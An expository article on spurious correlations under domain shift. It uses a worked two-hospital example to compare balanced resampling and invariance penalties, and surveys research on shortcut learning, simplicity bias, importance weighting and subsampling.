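# Spurious correlations under domain shift: balanced resampling compared with invariance-based losses

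## The problem and the two remedies

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link that helps a model predict labels in its training data but is not part of the task and may not hold elsewhere. Such links are common when the training data come from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or websites. The sources differ in how their data look, and often in how frequently each label occurs, so a model can detect the source and use it to predict the label. These predictions fail on data from other sources, or from the same sources once their label frequencies change. Both changes are forms of domain shift.

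Researchers have proposed many remedies, including balanced resampling and invariance-based losses. Balanced resampling changes the training data until the source no longer predicts the label. Invariance-based losses leave the data unchanged and add a term to the training objective that rewards predictions that hold across sources.

### An example with two hospitals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the best-known case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia itself.

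A simplified version with invented numbers makes the terms concrete. Two hospitals supply 1,000 training scans, and every scan carries its hospital's marker.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 400 |

Each hospital is a *domain*, a source or setting from which data come. Many papers call it an "environment", with the symbol E. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, formally defines a domain as a fixed probability distribution over inputs and labels, and treats the training data as a mixture of several such distributions.

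The marker is a *cue* (Z), a property of the input or its source that can predict the label. Here the cue is the source itself, so Z equals E, but the two can differ. In animal photographs from many cameras, for example, the domain is the camera, while the cue may be the grass behind the cows. A cue is *spurious*, as the marker is, when its link with the label is not part of the task and can change between domains.

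The scans also show a lung finding that agrees with the true diagnosis for 75% of patients, in each hospital and among both ill and healthy patients. This finding is a *core feature*, which means that its link with the label holds in every domain of interest, even if it doesn't predict the label perfectly.

One rule uses only the marker and predicts "ill" at A and "healthy" at B. It is right for 400 patients at each hospital, or 80%. A second rule uses only the lung finding and is right for 75%. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Between these two rules, ERM favours the one that uses the marker.

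Then suppose the rates swap, so that A has 100 ill and 400 healthy patients and B has 400 ill and 100 healthy. The marker rule is right for only 100 patients at each hospital, so its accuracy falls to 20%, while the lung rule's stays at 75%.

The marker rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works on data like the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other rules that fit the training examples. Only some of these rules also work on new examples from the same distribution, and only some of those work when the distribution changes. Shortcuts are in the second group but not the third. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same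 layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance once position no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training images could have shown that shape was the intended criterion.

A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue, so the table's four cells are the four groups. The marker rule averages 80% accuracy, but it scores 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two, the healthy patients at A and the ill patients at B. A model's *worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the marker rule and 75% for the lung rule. Accuracy on any new mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy as long as the kinds of patients within each group don't change.

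Trained networks show a similar but less stark gap. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. With ordinary training, a standard image network of the time reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

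### Two kinds of test

The swap of rates is a *correlation shift*, a change between training and use in how strongly the cue and the label go together. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a software package for testing text classifiers, measures the strength of this link as the logarithm of the share of positive cases at one source divided by the share at the other. In the training data above, the ratio is 80% to 20%, or 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. After the swap, the value is −1.39. It would be zero if both hospitals had the same share of ill patients.

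Such a shift can also happen without an epidemic. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in notes from two clinical sites. One site's training notes were selected in a way that raised the share with such mentions. In use, the model receives that site's ordinary notes and overestimates substance abuse there.

A change in the mix of the four groups can lower the marker rule's accuracy, but a change in the mix of hospitals alone does not. If A came to supply nine patients in ten while both hospitals kept their rates, the rule would still score 80%, because it is right for 80% of the patients at each.

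A second kind of test uses domains that are absent from the training data. For example, a hospital C might have its own marker. The marker rule gives no prediction for C, and it is hard to predict how a trained network would respond to an unfamiliar marker. The lung rule still scores 75%, but only if the finding means the same at C as at A and B, which no amount of data from A and B can guarantee. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, models are trained to detect tumors in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. Koh and colleagues usually report average performance on the new domains for such tests, and performance on the worst domain when all the test domains occur in training.

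In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) turned the distinction into two measurable quantities. Correlation shift comes from feature values that occur in both training and test data. For each value, one adds up the absolute changes in the label probabilities and multiplies the sum by the square root of the product of the value's training and test frequencies. The shift is half the total over all such values. Diversity shift comes from values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and equals half their summed frequencies. For the marker, the swap of rates gives a correlation shift of 0.6 and no diversity shift. A test at hospital C alone gives no correlation shift and a diversity shift of 1, the maximum. *OoD-Bench* estimated both quantities for existing datasets, and most had much of one and little of the other. A method's success on one kind of dataset is therefore weak evidence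 about the other kind. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* covers both tests, because it means accuracy on any data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

### The remedies applied to the example

*Joint balancing* means resampling or reweighting the data so that label and cue become statistically independent. The simplest way is *subsampling*, which here means keeping 100 patients from each group and discarding the other 600. In the remaining 400, each hospital has as many ill as healthy patients, so the marker rule scores 50%, the lung rule still scores 75%, and ordinary training now favours the lung finding. *Reweighting* keeps all the patients and draws the rare groups more often or gives them more weight in the loss, but the 200 patients in those groups then account for half the training signal.

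Resampling has to balance hospital and diagnosis jointly. The original 1,000 scans already include 500 from each hospital, and 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, so balancing the hospitals alone, or the diagnoses alone, would change nothing.

The other remedy keeps all 1,000 scans and adds an *invariance penalty*, a term in the training loss that grows when predictions, features, risks or gradients differ between domains. For example, a penalty on predictions is large for the marker rule, which flags every ill patient at A and none at B. It is zero for the lung rule, which flags 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy at both hospitals. The penalty has to compare patients with the same diagnosis, because A has more ill people. Over all patients, the lung rule flags 65% at A and 35% at B, so a penalty that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly penalize the lung rule. The penalty also needs enough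 weight in the loss, because the marker rule keeps its advantage of five percentage points on the unchanged data.

Balancing requires the value of the cue for every training example, while many penalties require only the domain. In the example, the cue and the domain coincide. When they don't, someone has to find the cue before balancing can start. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) consider this impractical for realistic problems with many spurious correlations in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

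Either remedy lowers accuracy if the rates at A and B stay the same. In that case, switching from the marker rule to the lung rule reduces a hospital's accuracy by five points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data.

### What "spurious" means

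In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 relied on causality. The most common objection to a correlation was that it fails to generalize (126 papers), followed by objections that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

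These readings can disagree. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon's phase. Neither causes the other, yet, as Bell and Wang point out, the link is stable and good enough for predicting tides. Direction also matters under the causal reading. The illness causes the lung finding, so the link between them counts as causal only under a definition that accepts a causal effect in either direction. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, uses such a definition, calling an association spurious if it reflects no direct causal effect between the two variables.

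Instability is also a difficult criterion to apply. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label, beyond the core feature, during training but adds none in use. The marker fits this definition if the hospitals' rates become equal. If the rates swap, the marker does the most damage as a shortcut, but it strictly falls outside the definition because it is still informative, with its correlation reversed.

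In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally call a correlation spurious when a model depends on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. They leave that judgement to the analyst in each application. For example, a doctor who wants a second reading of the lungs will reject the hospital marker, but a planner forecasting admissions may want it.

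*UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, starts with a purely statistical test, under which an attribute is spuriously correlated with a label if its presence changes the label's probability. The marker passes this test, but so does the lung finding, which raises the probability of illness from 50% to 75%. UNMASK therefore uses the test to collect candidates, then applies a causal analysis of what the model relies on. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein used a small artificial grammar to show that individual words correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, and concluded that only knowledge of the subject can identify the correlations that threaten robustness. He also offered a way to reconcile the causal and stability readings: changes between domains tend to alter frequencies, such as how often reviewers praise pizza, and leave the meanings of words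 alone, so non-causal links are more likely to break.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against removing all such correlations because language models need default assumptions. For example, the link between "capital of Brazil" and "Brasília" does not hold in every context, since the capital changed in 1960, but a model without it would be worse. Their objection applies to balancing away every correlation in a dataset. It is weaker against balancing a single cue, such as a hospital marker, that someone has examined and rejected.

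### One problem under several names

Geirhos and colleagues list older work on the same failure under covariate shift, anti-causal learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The last is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. The survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, adds neighbouring fields. Domain generalization targets domains absent from training, invariant learning looks for patterns that hold across domains, and group robustness focuses on the worst-performing groups. Researchers on clinical text call it confounding by provenance when the source of a note predicts its label.

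The vocabulary remains unsettled. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Their own proposal requires a core feature to always match the label, which would exclude the lung finding. The term "confounder" can also confuse readers who move between fields. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that it means a common cause of two variables in causal analysis, but many machine learning papers use it for the spurious cue itself.

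## Why trained models rely on domain-specific cues

Trained models may rely on a domain-specific cue in three situations. The cue may carry information that the core feature lacks, so that even the best classifier for the training data uses it. The cue may be easier to learn, which may lead gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the model's weights to lower the loss, to favour it. Finally, a model may use the cue even though a simple core feature determines every label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) distinguish these situations in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* because no single explanation covers them all.

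### The cue improves predictions on the training data

The first explanation is enough to account for the two-hospital example. The odds of illness are the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy, and independent pieces of evidence can be added when expressed as logarithms of odds. Hospital A has four ill patients for every healthy one, so its marker adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log odds of illness, while B's marker subtracts 1.39. A positive lung finding is three times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so it adds log 3, or 1.10, and a negative finding subtracts 1.10. The marker's and the finding's contributions can be added because the finding is equally reliable at both hospitals.

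| Hospital | Lung finding | Log-odds of illness | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 2.48 | 92% |
| A | Negative | 0.29 | 57% |
| B | Positive | −0.29 | 43% |
| B | Negative | −2.48 | 8% |

When the marker and the finding disagree, the marker outweighs the finding. The best classifier for the training data therefore makes the same decisions as the marker rule, and the lung finding affects only its confidence. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Its average is 0.56 for the best classifier that uses only the finding and 0.42 for the best one that uses both. ERM minimizes this average, so it favors relying on the marker even when the optimizer works correctly, and more scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't change that.

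A more accurate core feature would change the classifier's decisions but would not eliminate the marker's influence. If the finding agreed with the diagnosis for 85% of patients, it would shift the log-odds by 1.73 and outweigh the marker whenever the two disagreed, but the best classifier would still give patients with the same finding different probabilities at the two hospitals. The marker becomes useless only if the hospitals have equal rates of the diagnosis or the core feature determines the diagnosis in every case.

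Colored MNIST, a standard test with images of handwritten digits, has the same structure. The designers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) measured 23.7% test accuracy for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale versions of the images in *Gradient Starvation*.

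Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this explanation doesn't cover many common test datasets. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so the background gives no extra information to a classifier that recognizes the bird. The best classifier for the training data would ignore the background, yet trained networks use it.

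### Gradient descent favours simple and available features

Trained models rely on domain-specific cues partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and sometimes learn nothing else. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature, with one class above zero and the other below, needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, where the classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

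In one experiment, researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each sufficient to determine the label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples and checked whether the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. They measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. AUC fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the 5-slab features together. When they removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the more complex 5-slab features.

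Shah and colleagues also built images that paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Networks relied on the simpler feature even when doing so lowered their accuracy on data like the training data. When small networks were given a noisy linear feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex 7-slab features that allowed 100%, they scored about 95% and did not use the 7-slab features. Averaging several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not lead them to use the complex features.

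Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used these artificial datasets because they had no general definition of a "feature" and needed data in which the features were obvious. The paper gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

One possible mechanism is gradient starvation, a term that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With cross-entropy, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 50% when the log-odds of the correct label are 0, but only 0.7% when they reach 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently from a domain-specific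 cue therefore contributes almost nothing to learning the core feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect with two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly, opening a narrow straight gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimizers and common forms of regularization didn't restore the curved boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that, for two coupled features, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is effectively linear in its weights.

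Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of the usual large weights, which keeps the network from becoming too confident. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. On Colored MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, but that gain is weak evidence for starvation, because colour is the better predictor in the training domains. A rule based on colour alone scores 85% there, while the new model scored only 70.0%. The researchers chose the model's settings with access to the test domain, and would probably have rejected them if they had validated on the training domains.

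A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). They generated inputs from a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a cue that was right no more often than that. They then amplified the cue by up to 64 times as much as the core feature, which made it more available without adding information. Because even the optimal classifier uses a correlated cue to some extent, they measured only the reliance beyond that level, on a scale from −1 to 1.

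With enough amplification, networks favoured the cue even when it was less predictive, and in one example the excess reliance was 0.53. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. Object size had a similar effect in images, where a standard network favoured a larger shape over a smaller one whose colour predicted the label better. A proof for very wide two-layer networks also shows that linear networks have no such bias, while networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof uses several approximations and establishes the direction of the bias rather than its practical size.

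Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in bird photographs resampled from Waterbirds. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour reduced this drop in accuracy.

### A proof that the shortcut comes first

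In many of these proofs, a network's internal features stay nearly fixed during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network that learns its features. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, and equals the label except in a share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

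The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a new small batch of examples at each step. Earlier work showed that without the cue, such a network learns XOR from roughly *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with the cue present, the same amount of training produces a network that relies only on the cue. As *d* grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and to 0% on the others.

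Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, the two layers' weights for the cue come to agree in sign, so that each reinforces the other.
- The cue's weight then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar rate, but its additional push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, and the network soon predicts from the cue alone.
- In the rest of training, most examples already have confident, correct predictions. The cue's growth slows, and the gradient for the XOR feature becomes exponentially small, much as in gradient starvation.

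The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare. It also requires small initial weights, large batches, and suitable ranges for the learning rate and the network's width. When λ instead stays constant, simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn XOR and classify the exceptions correctly, with some units devoted to XOR and others still to the cue.

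In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) once the cue's weight has settled, where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning XOR takes more than four times as long at 1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a full network.

### The core feature is both simple and sufficient

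Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks that a model can solve without the cue. The core feature is linear and determines every label, while the cue is only partly predictive. They found that models trained in the ordinary way can still rely on the cue, because a spurious correlation skews the data in two ways, one statistical and one geometric.

Suppose cows are labeled +1 and camels −1. An animal's shape score equals its label, and its background score is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. 90% of the animals appear on their usual background. A linear classifier multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. An example's *margin* is this sum times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The smallest weights that give every animal a margin of at least 1 are 1 for shape and 0 for background. Gradient descent approaches this max-margin solution if it runs forever.

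At the start of training, however, every example has equal influence. All examples push the shape weight up, but only 90% push the background weight up, while 10% push it down. After one step the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and this reliance on the background fades very slowly. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the background weight settles at half the logarithm of 9, or 1.10, where the effects of the common and rare examples cancel out. The shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The background weight is still about 17% of the shape weight after 1,000 units of time, and 8% after a million. This lingering reliance on the background is the *statistical skew*. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the decay is similarly slow for all their tasks without a geometric skew, and slower when the correlation is stronger.

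In this small example, the classifier labels all four kinds of animal correctly throughout, so the remaining background weight causes errors only when a new image has a stronger cue or a less distinct shape. To test the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a matching cue and one with a contrary cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contrary ones ten to one. Networks trained on the duplicated data became more vulnerable to changes in the cue, although the duplicates added no new images.

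The *geometric skew* arises because a larger sample usually contains more hard cases. Suppose the least typical cow on grass has a shape score of only 0.4, the few cows on sand all score at least 1.6, and the camels mirror them. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 2.5 to give every animal a margin of 1. Weights of 1 for shape and 0.6 for background achieve the same margin, and because they are much smaller, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example rises from 0.4 to 0.86. The max-margin solution therefore uses the background. If the atypical cow appears on sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier labels it a camel.

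Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on image data that fitting a larger training set requires larger weights. They proved that the cue's weight must be substantial when fitting the exceptions alone requires much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. This is typically the case when there are few exceptions.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension equalled the label exactly, another was ten times larger in scale and matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on data where the 90% correlation was reversed. Relying on the larger dimension kept the weights small. The model then used the noise to memorize the exceptions, which doesn't carry over to new examples.

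This seems to contradict the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little bias towards available features, but the difference comes from the data. The two classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data, so the training loss has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. In Puli and colleagues' data, many solutions separate the classes perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights, which favours large-scale features.

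### What the causes imply for a remedy

When a domain-specific cue improves predictions on the training data, better optimization alone would not stop the model from relying on it. Joint balancing removes the cue's advantage by reducing its log-odds from 1.39 to zero, while an invariance penalty leaves that advantage in the data and has to outweigh it.

When a model relies on a cue because it is simpler than the core feature, balancing requires examples in which the two disagree. The paired digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues contain no such examples, so balancing can't be applied to them. An invariance penalty doesn't help either if the digit predicts the label perfectly in every domain. The remaining options are to collect different data, make the cue less available, or change the training procedure. When a dataset does contain such examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that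 discarding common examples will slow the learning of the cue, because it raises λ.

Models trained on balanced data can still perform worse on some groups or on new distributions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias causes harm even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva removed every spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors in a dataset, but their classifiers still did worse on new distributions than on the training distribution.

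Balancing methods also differ in which of the two skews they correct. Drawing rare examples more often removes the statistical skew but adds no new points, so the max-margin boundary stays the same. Subsampling can also reduce the geometric skew, because it removes many of the hard examples from the common groups. An invariance penalty based on training losses weakens once a model fits every training example, because the losses are then close to zero in all domains. Puli and colleagues instead proposed losses that push all margins towards the same value. They proved that in their linear example, exactly equal margins force the model to use only the core feature. Their method needs no cue labels for training.

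### From small models to large pretrained ones

None of these theorems predicts how much a large pretrained model will rely on a particular cue. Most describe linear models or networks with one hidden layer that start from random weights and learn a single task. LaBonte and Muthukumar also note that their own result covers only Boolean data with one cue and one core feature. The data used to train a large model contains many cues and many core features, and the theorems don't explain how these compete.

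Pretraining also changes the features a network starts with. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks usually relied more on whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read from the untrained network. Pretraining may already have made a complex core feature accessible, which would weaken the cue's advantage, and there is evidence that networks often learn core features alongside cues in ordinary training. But pretraining can also make cues accessible. When Hermann and colleagues repeated their bird experiments with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the availability of the background still affected how much the networks relied on it.

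## What balanced sampling does, in theory

Joint balancing gives each training example a weight that cancels the link between cue and label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the weight for an example with label Y and cue Z as

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

Each patient is weighted by P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z), which is how often their combination of label and cue would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it does occur. After weighting, each combination has the frequency P(Y) P(Z), so label and cue are independent. Patients with the same label and cue get the same weight, so the mix of patients within each of these groups doesn't change.

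In the two-hospital example, half the patients are ill and half come from each hospital, so if illness were independent of hospital, each group would contain 25% of the patients. Ill patients at A make up 40% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. Ill patients at B make up 10% and get a weight of 2.5.

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted count | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
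| Ill at A | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 100 |
| Healthy at A | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 100 |
| Ill at B | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 100 |
| Healthy at B | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 100 |

The best classifier for the weighted data ignores the marker. It gives a 75% probability of illness after a positive finding and 25% after a negative one, at either hospital.

Subsampling leads to the same classifier but keeps only 400 of the 1,000 patients. Reweighting seems less wasteful because its effective sample size, a common measure of the information in a weighted sample, is 640 patients. This is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Yet with large networks, subsampling often works at least as well.

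### Balancing only the labels or only the domains

The odds of illness are 4 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 4 at hospital B, so they differ by a factor of 16. Giving ill patients more weight multiplies the odds at both hospitals by the same number, so the factor stays at 16. Giving one hospital more weight scales its ill and healthy patients equally, so the odds at each hospital stay the same. Removing the difference requires weights that depend on both illness and hospital.

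In the training data of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). If blond and non-blond people get the same total weight, these shares become about 65% and 11%, and the odds of being blond still differ between women and men by a factor of 15.

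"Balanced" can mean two things. In the same dataset, the formula above gives blond men a weight of about 7 and makes 15% of each sex blond, the same share as in the whole dataset. Many researchers instead make all four groups equally large, which requires a weight of about 29 for blond men and makes half of each sex blond. Both versions remove the correlation, but a model trained on the second will overestimate how often people in ordinary photographs are blond, unless someone corrects its probabilities afterwards.

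### Why the effect of weights fades

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test labels on average, about as often as networks with the same weighting but different random starting points (78%).

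The form of the loss helps explain this. When an example has a large margin *m*, its cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−*m*). Multiplying the loss by a weight *w* gives e^(−(*m* − log *w*)), so the weight acts like reducing the margin by log *w*. This reduction is 5.5 for a weight of 256, and 1.39 for the fourfold difference in weights in the hospital example. A network that can fit every training example keeps increasing all its margins, so a fixed reduction matters less and less. For linear models, gradient descent ends at the max-margin solution, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

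Anything that keeps the margins small should therefore preserve the effect of the importance weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, restored some of this effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, though the reasons remained unclear. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalize large network weights, did not restore it.

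Stopping training early also preserves the effect of weighting. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their effect, while practitioners usually train such a model for three or four. The result is therefore a reason for caution about long training, but it doesn't prove that weights are useless. Byrd and Lipton also weighted classes rather than groups, so their experiments don't measure reliance on a cue.

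Removing examples had a lasting effect in the same experiments. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks classified more test images as the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not reverse this.

### Large networks memorize the rare groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, upweighting the rare examples so that all four groups counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks were overparameterized, meaning that they had more than enough capacity to fit every training example. They made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, even though their average test error was lower than the narrowest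 network's. They had memorized the blond men in the training data, using details that don't help to recognize other blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. Gradient descent favours small weights, and each memorized example makes them larger. In the two-hospital data, a network that follows the marker has to memorize the 200 patients for whom the marker is wrong, while one that follows the lung finding has to memorize 250. Gradient descent therefore favours the marker, and reweighting changes neither number. Subsampling to 100 patients per group leaves 200 exceptions to the marker but only 100 to the lung finding, so gradient descent then favours the lung finding.

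They proved a version of this for linear models with one core feature, one cue and many noise dimensions that the model can use to memorize examples. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of rare examples if the model uses the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature. With enough noise dimensions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, with or without reweighting. Without noise dimensions, a reweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one rare example in about 2,000, and a cue that is much less noisy than the core feature. In simulations with a milder imbalance of nine to one, the worst-group error still rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group.

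Memorization can also be harmful when the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. Idrissi and colleagues showed this in a linear example, similar to that of Puli and colleagues, in which a less reliable cue had four times the scale of the core feature. Reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right time, because worst-group accuracy declined after that point. Subsampling gave stable results.

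On CelebA, subsampling left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is also faster and less sensitive to the choice of regularization.

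### An argument from the tails of the data

Subsampling can also help when no feature is noisy enough to require much memorization. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain this using extreme values. A max-margin boundary lies midway between the nearest points of the two classes, so only the most extreme examples determine it. A larger sample usually contains examples that are more extreme, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller group.

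Suppose two classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread and different means, and the training data contain 10,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other. On average, the example nearest the other class lies about 3.85 standard deviations from its class mean in the larger class and about 2.51 in the smaller. A boundary halfway between these two examples is therefore shifted about 0.67 standard deviations from the midpoint of the means towards the smaller class. Keeping 100 examples of each class returns the boundary to the midpoint, on average. If the scores instead have a uniform distribution of width 1, both samples almost reach the edge of their distributions, so the boundary shifts by only about 0.005 and discarding data brings little benefit.

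With four groups defined by label and cue, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that if the common groups extend far enough beyond the rare ones, relative to the size of the cue, the classifier trained on all the data approaches the one that would be best if the rare groups didn't exist. In that case, subsampling lowers the worst-group error. If the groups have sharp edges, as uniform distributions do, the classifier approaches the ideal one without subsampling. The geometric skew described by Nagarajan and colleagues is therefore large only if the hard cases keep getting harder as the sample grows.

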